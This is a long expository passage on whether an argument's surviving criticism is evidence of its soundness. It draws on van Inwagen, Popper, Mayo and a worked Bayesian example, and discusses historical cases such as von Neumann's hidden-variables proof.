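# Does surviving criticism show that a philosophical argument is sound?

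## What does it mean for a philosophical argument to survive criticism?

Philosophers support their claims with arguments, which are groups of statements (the premises) offered as reasons for accepting a further statement (the conclusion). A philosopher who argues that nobody has free will, or that God does not exist, usually can't test the conclusion the way a chemist can test whether a white powder is salt, and has no accepted answer to check it against. So philosophers mostly judge an argument by how it fares against objections. Critics look for a fault, defenders reply, and an argument that goes years without being refuted gains standing. Many people also treat its survival as a sign that the argument is correct. Whether they should depends partly on what "surviving" means, and people use the word for several quite different things.

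### Soundness and refutation

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one may also have a true conclusion, for reasons the argument doesn't give.

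The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, examines an old argument that is short enough to show how criticism works. In outline:

1. God, if he exists, is all-powerful and morally perfect.
2. A being like that would not allow evil.
3. There is evil.
4. So there is no God.

The argument is valid. Hardly anyone denies that there is evil, and van Inwagen treats the first premise as part of what the word "God" means, so most of the dispute is about the second premise.

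If a critic shows that the second premise is false, the argument from evil fails, but atheism may still be true and other arguments for it may be sound. Many atheists also accept naturalism, the larger theory that nature is all there is. Naturalism could be true even if the argument from evil fails. It could also be false even if the argument is sound, because a world without God might still contain immaterial souls. Logic rules out only a sound argument with a false conclusion. Someone who is sure that God exists therefore has reason to think that one of the premises is false, but may have no idea which.

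In *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, Douglas Walton (2009) uses "objection" as the broadest term, which includes complaints that an argument is beside the point. A rebuttal is an argument meant to show that another argument is defective. A refutation is a successful rebuttal, so the arguer has to give up the original argument.

An objection can convince everyone who hears it and still be mistaken. Andrew Aberdein (2015) distinguishes "real losers", who lose a debate and are wrong, from "mere losers", who lose it and are right. Strictly, a refutation shows that an argument is unsound. A false refutation is an objection to a sound argument that people accept as fatal. An argument survives some amount of criticism if the people assessing it judge that nobody has refuted it. Unlike soundness, survival therefore depends on what people think of the objections.

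### Ways to object

The most direct objection to an argument denies one of its premises. Critics of the argument from evil usually say that God might have a good reason for allowing evil. They most often suggest free will, arguing that creatures who can love freely can also do harm, and that not even an all-powerful being could give them one ability without the other. Van Inwagen calls such a story a theodicy if its teller presents it as true, and a defence if its teller claims only that it is a real possibility.

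A critic can instead grant the premises and deny the inference. In one version of the argument, the atheist reasons that God wants there to be no evil and can bring about whatever he wants, so there would be no evil if God existed. Van Inwagen answers with a counterexample, a case where premises of that kind are true and the conclusion is false. Alice's mother is dying in great pain. Alice longs for her to die soon and has the drugs to bring it about, perhaps because she is a doctor. She does nothing, because she thinks it would be wrong or because she fears prosecution. So a person can want something and be able to bring it about, yet not do so. Counterexamples can also be used against any premise that is a general claim.

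Other objections point out an implausible consequence of an argument. For example, if a perfect being would allow no evil at all, then a single stubbed toe proves atheism, which seems absurd. The atheist can accept the consequence (philosophers call this biting the bullet) or replace the premise with a weaker one.

A critic may also build a parallel argument with the same form and an unacceptable conclusion, to show that the original proves too much. Van Inwagen's story of Clarissa can be used this way. Clarissa, a single mother, left her two small children alone late one night. A friend's Aunt Harriet reasons that a good mother would not do that, so Clarissa is not a good mother and is unfit to raise them. But perhaps one of the children fell ill and Clarissa, who has no phone or car, went out for help. If Aunt Harriet's reasoning is too hasty, the atheist's argument from evil may be too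 hasty in the same way. The atheist will reply that the cases differ, because an all-powerful being would not face limits like Clarissa's lack of a phone.

Some of these objections are more conclusive than others. The Alice case shows that wanting to do something and being able to do it don't entail doing it. A defender can still reply to the free-will story, the stubbed toe and Clarissa, and most philosophical objections are closer to these than to the Alice case.

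### Four things that people call survival

Sometimes an argument has survived because nobody objected. Daniel Dennett, in a passage that Aberdein quotes, complains that arguments of his that he considers unanswerable have often met with silence. One would expect silence if the arguments really were unanswerable, but just as much if few people had thought them worth answering.

In other cases critics objected and the defenders had good answers. Survival owes its reputation to cases like these, in which the objections could have defeated the argument. But the people who decide whether the answers were good may be no better able to judge them than the defenders who gave them.

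Defenders can also respond to an objection by revising the argument. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, set out a later version of the argument from evil: the world contains vast amounts of truly horrendous evil, there would be no such amounts if there were a God, so there is no God. The stubbed-toe objection does not apply to this version, but it did defeat the original, which this version replaces. Michael Cholbi, in a handout that appears in Daily Nous' *How Philosophers Respond to Objections*, lists modifying one's position among the standard replies, along with denying an objection or dismissing it as irrelevant. One reader commented that a modified position escapes the objection because it is in part a weaker claim. In the argument from evil, the revision weakens a premise but leaves the conclusion unchanged, which serves the atheist well.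 If a revision weakens the conclusion itself, the surviving argument may no longer address the original dispute.

Finally, an argument may survive in the sense that people continue to accept it. Nathan Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, cites a survey in which 72.8 percent of academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3 percent of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists know the argument from evil best, but theists may also be more likely to take up the speciality, so neither figure is much evidence for or against the argument. Nathan Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, argues more generally that agreement among experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for an argument to be conclusive. Experts can share a bias, and some of them may never have heard of a good argument. Even an argument that every rational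 person ought to accept at the time can have a false conclusion. Ballantyne's example is the nineteenth-century case for the luminiferous ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light.

The belief that surviving criticism matters has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, being able to answer every known objection is the closest philosophy can get to truth. This has some plausibility because, without an independent check, it is hard to say what would come closer. But two incompatible positions can each have an answer to every objection, though at most one is true, and the known objections are only those people have happened to think of. In the weak form, survival is some evidence of soundness, and its strength depends on how likely critics were to find a flaw if there was one. This is much easier to believe, but it gives little guidance until someone estimates how strong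 the evidence is.

### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

One way to make the idea of surviving criticism more exact is to describe the best criticism imaginable and ask which arguments would survive it. Van Inwagen does this in a later book, also called *The Problem of Evil* (2006). Fischer and Tognazzini recount that he first considers two standards he finds too high, because no argument for a substantive philosophical claim could meet them. The first requires an argument so powerful that no rational person could resist it. Here he recalls Robert Nozick's joke that an adequate argument would kill anyone who understood the premises and refused the conclusion. The second requires an argument that would convert a determined opponent.

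In Peter van Inwagen's test, a proponent argues for a claim before a group of ideal agnostics, who have no opinion on the question and no preference about the answer, while an ideal opponent does everything rationally possible to keep them from being convinced. The argument succeeds if the proponent could eventually bring the agnostics to believe the claim. According to Xingming Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, everyone present has the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, honesty, inhuman patience and unlimited time, along with a quiet room, a blackboard and enough chalk.

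Neither debater is trying to persuade the other, so the proponent may use a premise that the opponent rejects, as long as the agnostics will accept it. The opponent only has to leave the agnostics thinking that one of the premises may, for all they know, be false, and need not prove that it is. The possibility must be one the agnostics take seriously. As van Inwagen points out, no lawyer raises real doubt in a jury by suggesting that the client may have had an identical twin whose records have all been lost.

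An argument fails this test if the agnostics remain undecided, even if no one has refuted it and it is sound. Passing the test does not guarantee soundness either, because van Inwagen draws the agnostics from our own time and culture, and they share its common beliefs, including the false ones. He suggests that an argument for infinite space might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but might not convince a present-day one.

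Van Inwagen concludes that every well-known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails, including the argument from evil. He reasons that if any of them could convince ideal agnostics, its conclusion would very probably have wider support among philosophers than any such thesis has. Fischer and Tognazzini find this puzzling, since he rejected the stricter tests because nothing could pass them. They suggest counting an argument as successful to some degree if it makes a neutral listener more inclined to accept the conclusion.

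Hanna traces the bleak verdict to two problems with van Inwagen's criterion. Van Inwagen does not say how much proof the agnostics require. If they want proof beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal jury does, they will reject arguments that would satisfy people who ask only whether the conclusion is more likely true than not. He also assumes that they would all respond alike, though even ideal reasoners might have different intuitions. On Hanna's revised criterion, an argument succeeds if enough of the ideal audience would judge that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. The appropriate standard is the weakest one at which the argument could give people knowledge of its conclusion, if the conclusion is true.

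Hanna favours lenient standards partly because strict ones undermine themselves. The argument that philosophy requires proof beyond reasonable doubt is almost certainly open to reasonable doubt. So if all philosophers knew the arguments for some thesis and 70 percent accepted it, the disagreement of the other 30 percent would not show that the arguments had failed. This seems right, but we cannot apply the revised criterion until we settle how many people are enough and how much justification knowledge requires, and philosophers disagree about the latter too.

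David Alexander, in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, thinks that the test has consequences nobody should want to accept. Most people had no view on most philosophical questions before they heard the arguments. If ideal agnostics would remain agnostic after hearing all the arguments, and people should try to be ideally rational, then those people should have remained agnostic permanently.

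Alexander also asks what the debaters themselves are doing. Van Inwagen imagines Norma, who denies that there are universals (properties, such as redness, that many things can share), and Ronald, who believes in them. Norma gives the agnostics every argument she has, but they remain unpersuaded. Her reason for still denying universals cannot be an argument, or it would have persuaded them.

Finally, Alexander objects that the test makes the argument from evil too easy to defeat. A critic could cite the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the idea of God. That argument would convert few agnostics, but for all anyone knows it is sound, and if it is, the argument from evil has a false premise.

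This last complaint looks the weakest, because van Inwagen asks for a live possibility and the agnostics might not grant that the ontological argument is one. The question about Norma is harder. Van Inwagen may accept where it leads, since Hanna cites an earlier essay in which he holds that he is justified in some controversial beliefs and suggests that certain people have an "insight" that others lack. In that case Norma may be entitled to her view, but not because of how her arguments have fared in debate.

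Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object to testing arguments on an ideal audience of perfectly rational agnostics. They say an obviously valid argument from premises that everyone knows would surely succeed, yet it could not convert these agnostics, who would already have drawn its conclusion. Hu replies that a person can know two things for years without thinking of them together, and that an argument may succeed by connecting them. For this reply to work, Hu has to deny the agnostics unlimited thinking time before the debate, which makes them slightly less ideal.

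Real debates are much further from the ideal. They seldom last two hours, many listeners have already taken sides, and a speaker can win because the audience misheard the reply or because time ran out before the best objection was raised. We also can't check how the ideal debate would turn out. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theist reviewing *Being, Freedom, and Method*, a collection of essays on van Inwagen's work, thinks that only God has much chance of knowing what a truly ideal audience would conclude.

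Van Inwagen imagines an ideal opponent who misses nothing that a reasoner of the time could find, and he holds that long examination by well-informed and reasonable people comes close enough to facing such an opponent. On Hu's reading, an argument is probably bad if its conclusion is still highly controversial after such an examination, and probably good if the controversy has died down. The first inference assumes that good arguments eventually win people over, and the second assumes that critics catch the bad ones. The first assumption could hold without the second, because a profession could be quick to accept good arguments but slow to notice faults. Unlike the ideal opponent, actual critics have limited time and allegiances of their own, and how often they find the flaw in an unsound argument is a factual question.

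## Does surviving attempts at refutation make a claim more credible?

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962) perhaps did more than anyone to make surviving criticism a respectable standard for theories, but he denied that it makes a theory more probable. On his account, scientists guess at theories and then try to refute them. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Popper called a theory corroborated to the extent that it has stood up to severe tests so far. People can compare theories by their corroboration, but he thought this compared only their past results.

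Popper even held that all theories have a probability of zero, although a theory's degree of corroboration can come close to its maximum of one. Roughly, his reason was that a universal law covers an unlimited number of cases, and he thought it had no chance of holding in all of them. He didn't see this as bad news, because the more a theory rules out, the more ways it can be false, so anyone who wanted only high probability would do best to say almost nothing. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, David Miller (2014), who defends Popper's views, accordingly measures a claim's content as one minus its probability.

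### Why rely on a well-tested theory?

Popper's account can accommodate predictions made to test theories, but Wesley Salmon (1981) argues in *Rational Prediction* that it can't supply a reason to think that one theory will predict better than another. In his example, a physicist on a plane predicts that a helium balloon will move forward when the plane accelerates. A flight attendant bets that it won't, and the physicist wins. The prediction tests the theory that loose objects in the cabin always move backwards, but someone betting on the outcome also needs such a reason.

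Past observations alone entail nothing about the future, so a prediction needs a general theory as a premise. Infinitely many theories fit all the observations so far, and someone free to choose among them could predict anything. Popper advises using the best-corroborated theory, but he insists that corroboration is a report on past performance and no basis for predicting future performance. Salmon argues that, if so, nobody has a reason to expect the best-corroborated theory to predict better than its rivals.

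John Watkins, a follower of Popper, replied that a person who has to act should choose the better corroborated of two theories because there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon points out that the person could toss a coin, or choose the theory whose wording has fewer letters. Watkins must mean that there is no other *rational* basis for choosing, but then he has assumed that corroboration is a rational one. Popper similarly replied that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answers that if no method of prediction has any rational support, someone could defend relying on fortune cookies in the same words.

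Popper also suggested criticising proposals for action directly. Critics will use the best-tested theories, and proposals that ignore those theories will fail under that criticism. He said critics should use these theories because it is rational to adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. This doesn't help much, since Salmon disputes whether having withstood criticism is any reason to rely on something.

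Some of Popper's followers concede part of this. Danny Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, thinks that Popper solved the theoretical problem but contradicted himself about action. Frederick argues that advice to act on the best-tested theory makes sense only if that theory will keep succeeding, which is the sort of assumption Popper rejected. He concludes that it is rational either to act on the best-tested theory or to act against it. For example, Galileo built a telescope although the most advanced optical theory ruled one out, and Edison made an electric light that scientists thought impossible. Frederick's position is consistent but hard to accept. He notes that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies doesn't have to jump from a tenth-storey window, but on his view nobody has grounds for thinking that the jump would even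 probably end badly.

Miller thinks Salmon's criticism is mistaken. He says that people use theories to rule actions out, and that the idea of acting "on the basis of" a theory is a logical error. His *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) gives the example of someone with a headache who can take either aspirin or an untested remedy, mackerel and marmalade macaroons. In his view, the aspirin's past success does not justify taking it, but what we know of biochemistry probably rules out the macaroons.

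Miller finds the choice harder to explain when people have tested both remedies and found that aspirin works 99 percent of the time and macaroons 2 percent, because neither is then ruled out. He tries an explanation based on the price of insurance, but admits grave doubts about it and asks his audience what is wrong with it. His treatment of the easier case also seems incomplete. A theory on which macaroons start curing headaches tomorrow and aspirin stops fits the evidence so far as well as ordinary biochemistry does. Someone who uses biochemistry to rule out the macaroons has already chosen between the two theories, so Salmon can again ask for the reason for that choice.

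Salmon seems to be right that anyone who treats survival as a reason for confidence is making an inductive assumption that passing such tests so far is evidence about something beyond the tests. Popper refused to make that assumption, but a philosopher who does the same is not justified in becoming more confident in an argument because its critics have failed.

### Criticising theories that cannot be refuted

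Philosophy faces a further problem because observation can't refute most philosophical theories. Popper lists five that he was sure were false but thought irrefutable. They include determinism, the theory that the present state of the world fixes its whole future, and idealism, which he shortens to "the world is my dream". No experience could contradict either of these.

A theory that cannot be refuted will survive every attempt to refute it. Popper shows that this has nothing to do with whether the theory is true, since determinism and its opposite are both irrefutable. He also gives the example of a claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced properly. Nobody can refute this claim, because nobody can try every formula with every pronunciation, but everything we know about disease counts against it.

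Popper thought that irrefutable theories were still open to criticism, because people put them forward to solve problems. A critic can ask whether the theory solves its problem or merely shifts it, whether another theory solves it better, and whether the solution conflicts with theories needed elsewhere. Popper's example is David Hume, who believed that all knowledge consists of sense-impressions and the associations between them. Hume reluctantly became an idealist because he could not infer a world outside the mind from sense-impressions. A critic can't refute his idealism but can attack the theory of learning that led him to it. Similarly, Immanuel Kant accepted determinism about the observable world because he thought it followed from Newton's physics. Popper was confident that Kant would have given it up if someone had clearly proved that it doesn't follow.

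In both cases the critic attacks the argument for the theory, and an argument may be refutable even when its conclusion is not. So an argument's survival can be informative even when the theory's survival is not. But several of Popper's questions, such as whether a solution is simple or fruitful, require a comparison and rarely lead to a refutation. Popper accepted this, and thought that decisions about mathematical theories are generally final but the solution of a philosophical problem never is.

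### Openness to criticism

William Bartley, a student of Popper's, held that rationality consists entirely in openness to criticism. On the older view, people should accept only what they can justify by argument or experience, but nobody can justify the view itself in that way. Popper had therefore described the decision to be rational as a kind of faith in reason. Bartley worried that this gave dogmatists an excuse, because rationalists who start from faith themselves can hardly complain about anyone else's. His book *The Retreat to Commitment*, as quoted in *A Pancritical Paradox?* (2011), defines the rational person as one who holds every position open to criticism, including the most fundamental standards and this policy itself.

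As Miller explains it, a follower of Bartley who is asked "Why do you think that?" answers "What is wrong with thinking that?" The policy applies to itself without circularity, because nobody has to justify it first. Bartley exempted some basic logical laws from criticism, but Miller thinks that he didn't need to, even though critics must rely on logic. If a critic derives a counterexample to a rule of inference using only that rule, then the rule is invalid, because its validity would imply its invalidity.

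Neither of them treats the absence of successful criticism as support. Miller holds in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) that the failure to refute a conjecture provides "no shred of justification for it", and he applies this to his own philosophy too. This makes it unclear what a person gains by being open to criticism. The conference paper *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* (2007) illustrates the problem with two people who believe something equally strongly. One will never give it up, while the other would reconsider if given a good objection. If the second is no better placed than the first, it is hard to see why anyone should recommend the critical attitude.

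Before anyone criticizes a belief, an open-minded believer may have no advantage over a dogmatist with respect to it. A dogmatist would still hold the belief after ten years of objections, however good they were, so his persistence is no evidence for it. If the open-minded believer still holds it after those ten years, that is some evidence for it, provided that her critics were competent. Bartley's attitude of openness to criticism allows a flaw to count against a belief once someone finds it, but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

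### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, makes that missing condition central to her account of evidence. Mayo (2024) holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if, and only if, it was. She calls that probability the severity of the test. For example, finding no misprints on a page is good evidence that there are none if the reader is a proofreader who catches nearly all of them, but very weak evidence if the reader is a friend who only glanced at the page.

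In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, Mayo (2006) argues that Popper and his followers relied on this intuition without justifying it. She mainly criticizes Alan Musgrave, who holds that it is reasonable to believe whatever has best withstood serious criticism. Musgrave takes this as a reason for *believing* the hypothesis, though not a reason for the hypothesis itself. Mayo agrees that there can be one without the other. For example, if patients tolerate treatment better when they believe they can wish their disease away, that is a reason for them to believe it but not evidence that it is true.

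Her objection is that the theory that has *best* withstood criticism may have withstood hardly any. It may be the first that anyone proposed, or its only rival may have faced even weaker criticism. Believing such theories is an unreliable policy, because false theories often withstand criticism better than their rivals. Popper did say that tests should be sincere attempts to overthrow a theory. But a sincere critic may look in the wrong place, and *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) points out that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough.

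This seems to correctly identify what is missing in Popper, and it applies easily to philosophy. A thesis with one neglected rival may be the best-defended position on its question even though it has faced very little criticism that could have exposed a mistake.

However, Mayo does not think that passing a severe test makes a claim probable. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2019), she says that looking for well-tested claims is a different goal from looking for highly probable ones. A dull claim may be very probable even though nobody has tested it. Someone who wants to know how confident to be in an argument needs to consider both how severely it was tested and how likely it was to be sound before the criticism began.

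### How much confidence survival adds

Imagine 1,000 philosophical arguments, of which 300 are sound, so each starts with a 30 percent chance of being sound. Ten critics examine each argument. If it is unsound, each critic has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, whatever the others have found. Critics never mistakenly discredit a sound argument, and everyone recognises a flaw when a critic points it out.

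All 300 sound arguments survive. An unsound argument survives only if all ten critics miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or 0.107, so about 75 of the 700 unsound arguments survive. That makes about 375 survivors, of which 300 are sound, so confidence in any one of them should be about 80 percent.

The same reasoning in general form is Bayes' theorem:

odds after survival = odds before × (probability that a sound argument survives ÷ probability that an unsound argument survives)

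The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of survival. Here the odds start at 300 to 700, or 0.43, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.107, or 9.3. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 1, which is 80 percent again. Since a sound argument always has a true conclusion, confidence in the conclusion should be at least 80 percent.

The result depends heavily on the critics being independent. Suppose that 40 percent of the flaws lie in a shared blind spot, perhaps because all the critics had the same training and would never question a certain assumption. Then no critic will find the flaws in 280 of the unsound arguments. The critics also miss about 45 of the other 420 by chance, which leaves 325 unsound survivors against 300 sound ones and puts confidence at 48 percent. A thousand more critics from the same group would remove those 45 but leave the 280, so the likelihood ratio can never rise above 1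 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and confidence can never rise above about 52 percent.

How much confidence should rise therefore depends heavily on who the next critics are. If ten more from the same group found no flaw, confidence would rise from 48 to 51 percent. It would rise to about 90 percent if the ten were outsiders who were no cleverer but did not share the blind spot, so that each had a 20 percent chance of finding any flaw.

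Critics can also wrongly reject sound arguments. If each critic has a 5 percent chance of doing so, then in the case without a blind spot only 0.95^10, or 60 percent, of the sound arguments survive. That leaves about 180 sound survivors and 75 unsound ones, so confidence that a survivor is sound drops from 80 to about 70 percent. But bad objections may also defeat unsound arguments. If they do so at the same extra rate, the number of unsound survivors shrinks in the same proportion and confidence returns to 80 percent, though critics have still wrongly rejected about 120 sound arguments. If critics were no better at defeating unsound arguments than sound ones, the ratio would be 1 and survival would not be evidence of soundness.

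A skilful defender can have nearly the same effect. Suppose that critics find flaws as often as before, but the defender of an unsound argument persuades everyone half the time that the flaw is harmless. Each critic then has only a 10 percent chance of refuting the argument, and confidence in an argument that survives is 55 percent. If the defender succeeds nine times out of ten, it is 34 percent. If the defender always succeeds, all 700 unsound arguments survive, and confidence stays at its initial 30 percent however many objections fail.

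### Objections to the calculation

Popper would have rejected the starting figure of 30 percent, because he held that every universal theory has probability zero. Any argument for such a theory would then also have zero probability of being sound, since a sound argument has a true conclusion. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. But this means that nothing that happened afterwards could change the starting probability, and most people who assign probabilities to beliefs don't accept that every universal theory has probability zero.

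Popperians also deny that we should aim for high probability, since bold theories are improbable. This is reasonable advice about which theories to propose. It is less relevant to judging whether an existing argument is sound, because what the argument claims is already fixed.

Their deeper objection is to induction. Anyone who puts the detection rate at 20 percent has presumably based it on how critics did in the past, and is assuming that critics will do about as well with the present argument. Miller would not grant that assumption, because he does not think arguments can provide even inconclusive support. His position is consistent, but Mayo accuses critical rationalists of a "bait and switch" because they talk of severe tests while denying that such tests reliably find errors. If the tests are unreliable, it is hard to see why we should prefer a theory that has survived them.

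Mayo (2025) has a different objection to likelihood ratios in statistics. Because they depend only on how probable the data are under two hypotheses, Mayo argues, they ignore features of the procedure that affect how often it leads to error, such as whether the researchers kept collecting data until they liked the result. This objection is weaker against the ratio used here, because the probability that an unsound argument survives is itself an error rate. But that probability has to be calculated for the whole procedure. If a defender shows an unsound argument to twenty separate panels of ten critics and reports only a panel that found nothing, the chance of having such a panel to report is about 90 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for a single panel.

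Philosophers have very little evidence to guide their choice of numbers. Measuring a detection rate directly would require a collection of arguments already known to be unsound, and philosophers usually disagree about which arguments those are. Mayo describes a related difficulty for Popper. The statement that a theory is false covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and one of those might make the data just as probable as the theory does. Similarly, "unsound" covers kinds of mistake that no one has yet imagined, and there is no obvious way to estimate how often critics would notice them.

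The answer is sensitive to these guesses. The table varies the detection rate, keeping the ten critics and the starting probability of 0.3 and assuming no false refutations or escapes.

| Chance that each critic finds a flaw outside any blind spot | Confidence with no blind spot | Confidence if 40 percent of flaws lie in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 42 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 percent | 55 percent | 41 percent |
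| 20 percent | 80 percent | 48 percent |
| 40 percent | 99 percent | 51 percent |

Reasonable people could end up almost anywhere between mild doubt and near certainty if critics have no blind spot, but if they have one, better critics make little difference. The starting probability also matters. With a detection rate of 20 percent and no blind spot, someone who starts at 10 percent ends at 51 percent, and someone who starts at 50 percent ends at 90 percent.

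Even the number of critics is uncertain. A famous argument may have had thousands of readers, but most of them were not looking for a flaw, and some who found one may not have published it. When a defender revises the argument, earlier critics have tested only the parts that haven't changed. Arguments that people accepted for a long time before someone found the flaw give some idea of how slowly critics work, but they leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet.

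## What do long-accepted arguments later found faulty show?

Some arguments were accepted for decades or even centuries before anyone showed what was wrong with them. Their histories give some idea of why critics missed the flaws, which is more useful for judging arguments that are still accepted than knowing how long the flaws lasted.

### Infinite collections

Many philosophers used to argue that an infinite collection is impossible because it would break Euclid's rule that a whole is greater than its part. If there were a collection of all the whole numbers, each number could be paired with its square (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on). No number or square would be left over, so there would be as many squares as numbers. But the squares are only some of the numbers, so the part would be as great as the whole.

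Galileo described this pairing in 1638 and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite quantities. Leibniz concluded that a number of all numbers is a contradiction. John Philoponus had made a related argument in the sixth century. He said the world must have had a beginning, because an infinite past would keep getting longer, and nothing can be larger than the infinite. So reasoning of this kind was respectable for about 1,300 years.

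In the 1870s Georg Cantor began to treat two collections as the same size whenever their members can be paired off with none left over. In 1888 Richard Dedekind turned the supposed absurdity into a definition, on which a collection is infinite if it can be paired off with a part of itself. Their work exposed an ambiguity in "greater". One collection may be greater than another because it contains everything in the other and more, or because every attempt to pair them off leaves some of its members over. A finite collection that is greater in the first sense is also greater in the second. The numbers are greater than the squares in the first sense but equal to them in the second, and this is not a contradiction. Gregory of Rimini had drawn a similar distinction in the 1340s, but it didn't settle the matter.

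Hardly any mathematicians now think that infinite collections are contradictory. William Lane Craig, a philosopher of religion, accepts that Cantor's mathematics is consistent but denies that infinitely many *things* could exist, partly because he finds it absurd that a full hotel with infinitely many rooms could still take new guests. The mathematicians Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso have found a way to assign sizes to infinite collections so that a whole is always larger than its part, but they have to deny that collections whose members can be paired off are always equal in size. Neither view supports the old argument, which depends on the part-whole rule and the pairing rule both holding in the same sense of "greater".

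### The geometry of space

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that space must obey Euclid's geometry. He thought we know that two straight lines *cannot* enclose a space. Experience could teach us only that no two straight lines have done so yet, and the claim doesn't follow from the meanings of "two" and "straight" either. Kant concluded that space is a form our minds give to whatever we perceive, so everything we perceive has to fit Euclid's axioms.

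Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published geometries that reject Euclid's axiom about parallel lines around 1830, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that these are consistent if Euclid's is. Kant could have accepted this result, though it is often cited as refuting him, because he never thought that denying the axioms was self-contradictory. If it were, he would not have needed a special explanation of how we know them. The suggestion that actual space might not be Euclidean was more damaging. Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1870s that we could imagine what living in a non-Euclidean space would be like. In Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915), which has since passed many tests, matter curves space and time. If space need not be Euclidean, then Kant and his readers did not know that it had to be, and the argument's starting point is false.

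Ernst Cassirer, a leading neo-Kantian, defended Kant in 1921 by arguing that the mind contributes only the general idea of spatial order and that physics can choose the geometry. P. F. Strawson later suggested that Kant was right about space as we picture it. Both positions may be correct, but neither implies that physical space must be Euclidean, which is what Kant's argument was supposed to establish.

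The mistake in Kant's premise took about 90 years to expose if one counts to Helmholtz, or 135 if one counts to Einstein. In the 1780s almost everyone who could have criticised the premise also took Euclid's geometry to be the only one, so they were poorly placed to notice the mistake.

### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that further facts about a system, called hidden variables, determined each result, so that the probabilities reflected our ignorance of them. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many people took to rule out hidden variables.

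Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out his four assumptions, which come to roughly this:

1. Every measurable quantity has an average over a large group of systems.
2. The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody could measure the quantities together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator (a kind of mathematical object), and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
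4. A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann derived from these assumptions that the average of a quantity *R* has the form Tr(*UR*), where *R* also stands for the quantity's operator, *U* is an operator that describes the group of systems, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Whatever *U* is, the results for some quantities will vary from system to system. But fixing the hidden variables should remove all variation, so a hidden-variable theory must violate at least one of the assumptions.

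The faulty assumption is the rule about averages of sums. Measuring an electron's spin in direction *x* or direction *y* gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. The sum of the two operators corresponds to a quantity that is measured separately, in a third direction, and the result is about +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables fixed all three results for a single electron, the third could not be the sum of the first two, which can only be 2, 0 or −2. The averages over a large group can still add up. A hidden-variable theory needs them to add up only for the groups that quantum mechanics describes, but von Neumann also required it for subgroups in which the hidden variables are fixed.

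Grete Hermann, a German philosopher, published this objection in 1935 and wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), her work remained largely unknown, and physicists generally accepted the proof until David Bohm produced a working hidden-variable theory in 1952. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022) reports that nobody could reconcile this counterexample with the proof. John Bell explained the conflict in 1966, without knowing of Hermann, and later told a magazine that the proof was foolish.

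Hermann's objection was not entirely ignored, although Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, wrote that everyone seemed to have ignored her. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, found from her letters that she had sent an earlier version of it to leading physicists in 1933, and that Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read it and took it seriously. Von Weizsäcker replied that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables, but that there were weighty physical reasons against them. After months of discussion with Heisenberg, Hermann came to agree. So some of the most influential people in the field conceded the objection's main point within two years, but they went on believing the conclusion for other reasons, and the proof kept its reputation.

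Scholars still disagree about whether von Neumann himself was wrong. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that the rule about averages is a definition. If nobody can measure two quantities together, it isn't clear what their "sum" means, so von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average is the sum of the two averages. On this reading, the theorem correctly shows that the quantities in a hidden-variable theory can't correspond to operators in the way quantum mechanics requires. In Bohm's theory, they don't. In one of his examples, a particle is at rest in a box, but measuring its momentum changes its state and gives a nonzero result. Dieks adds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every possible hidden-variable theory, and that von Neumann said it would be an exaggeration to call causality finished.

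Mermin and Schack reply that the assumption about sums of operators already defines the sum. The rule about averages is then a further claim, which might be false, and von Neumann overlooked it when he considered what a hidden-variable theory would have to give up. They seem to be right, although the passages Dieks quotes show that von Neumann's conclusion was more guarded than its reputation suggests. Both sides accept that the theorem follows from its assumptions and that it leaves room for theories like Bohm's. The argument many physicists drew from it, that no hidden-variable theory is possible, was therefore unsound, whether or not von Neumann intended it.

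### Closeness to truth

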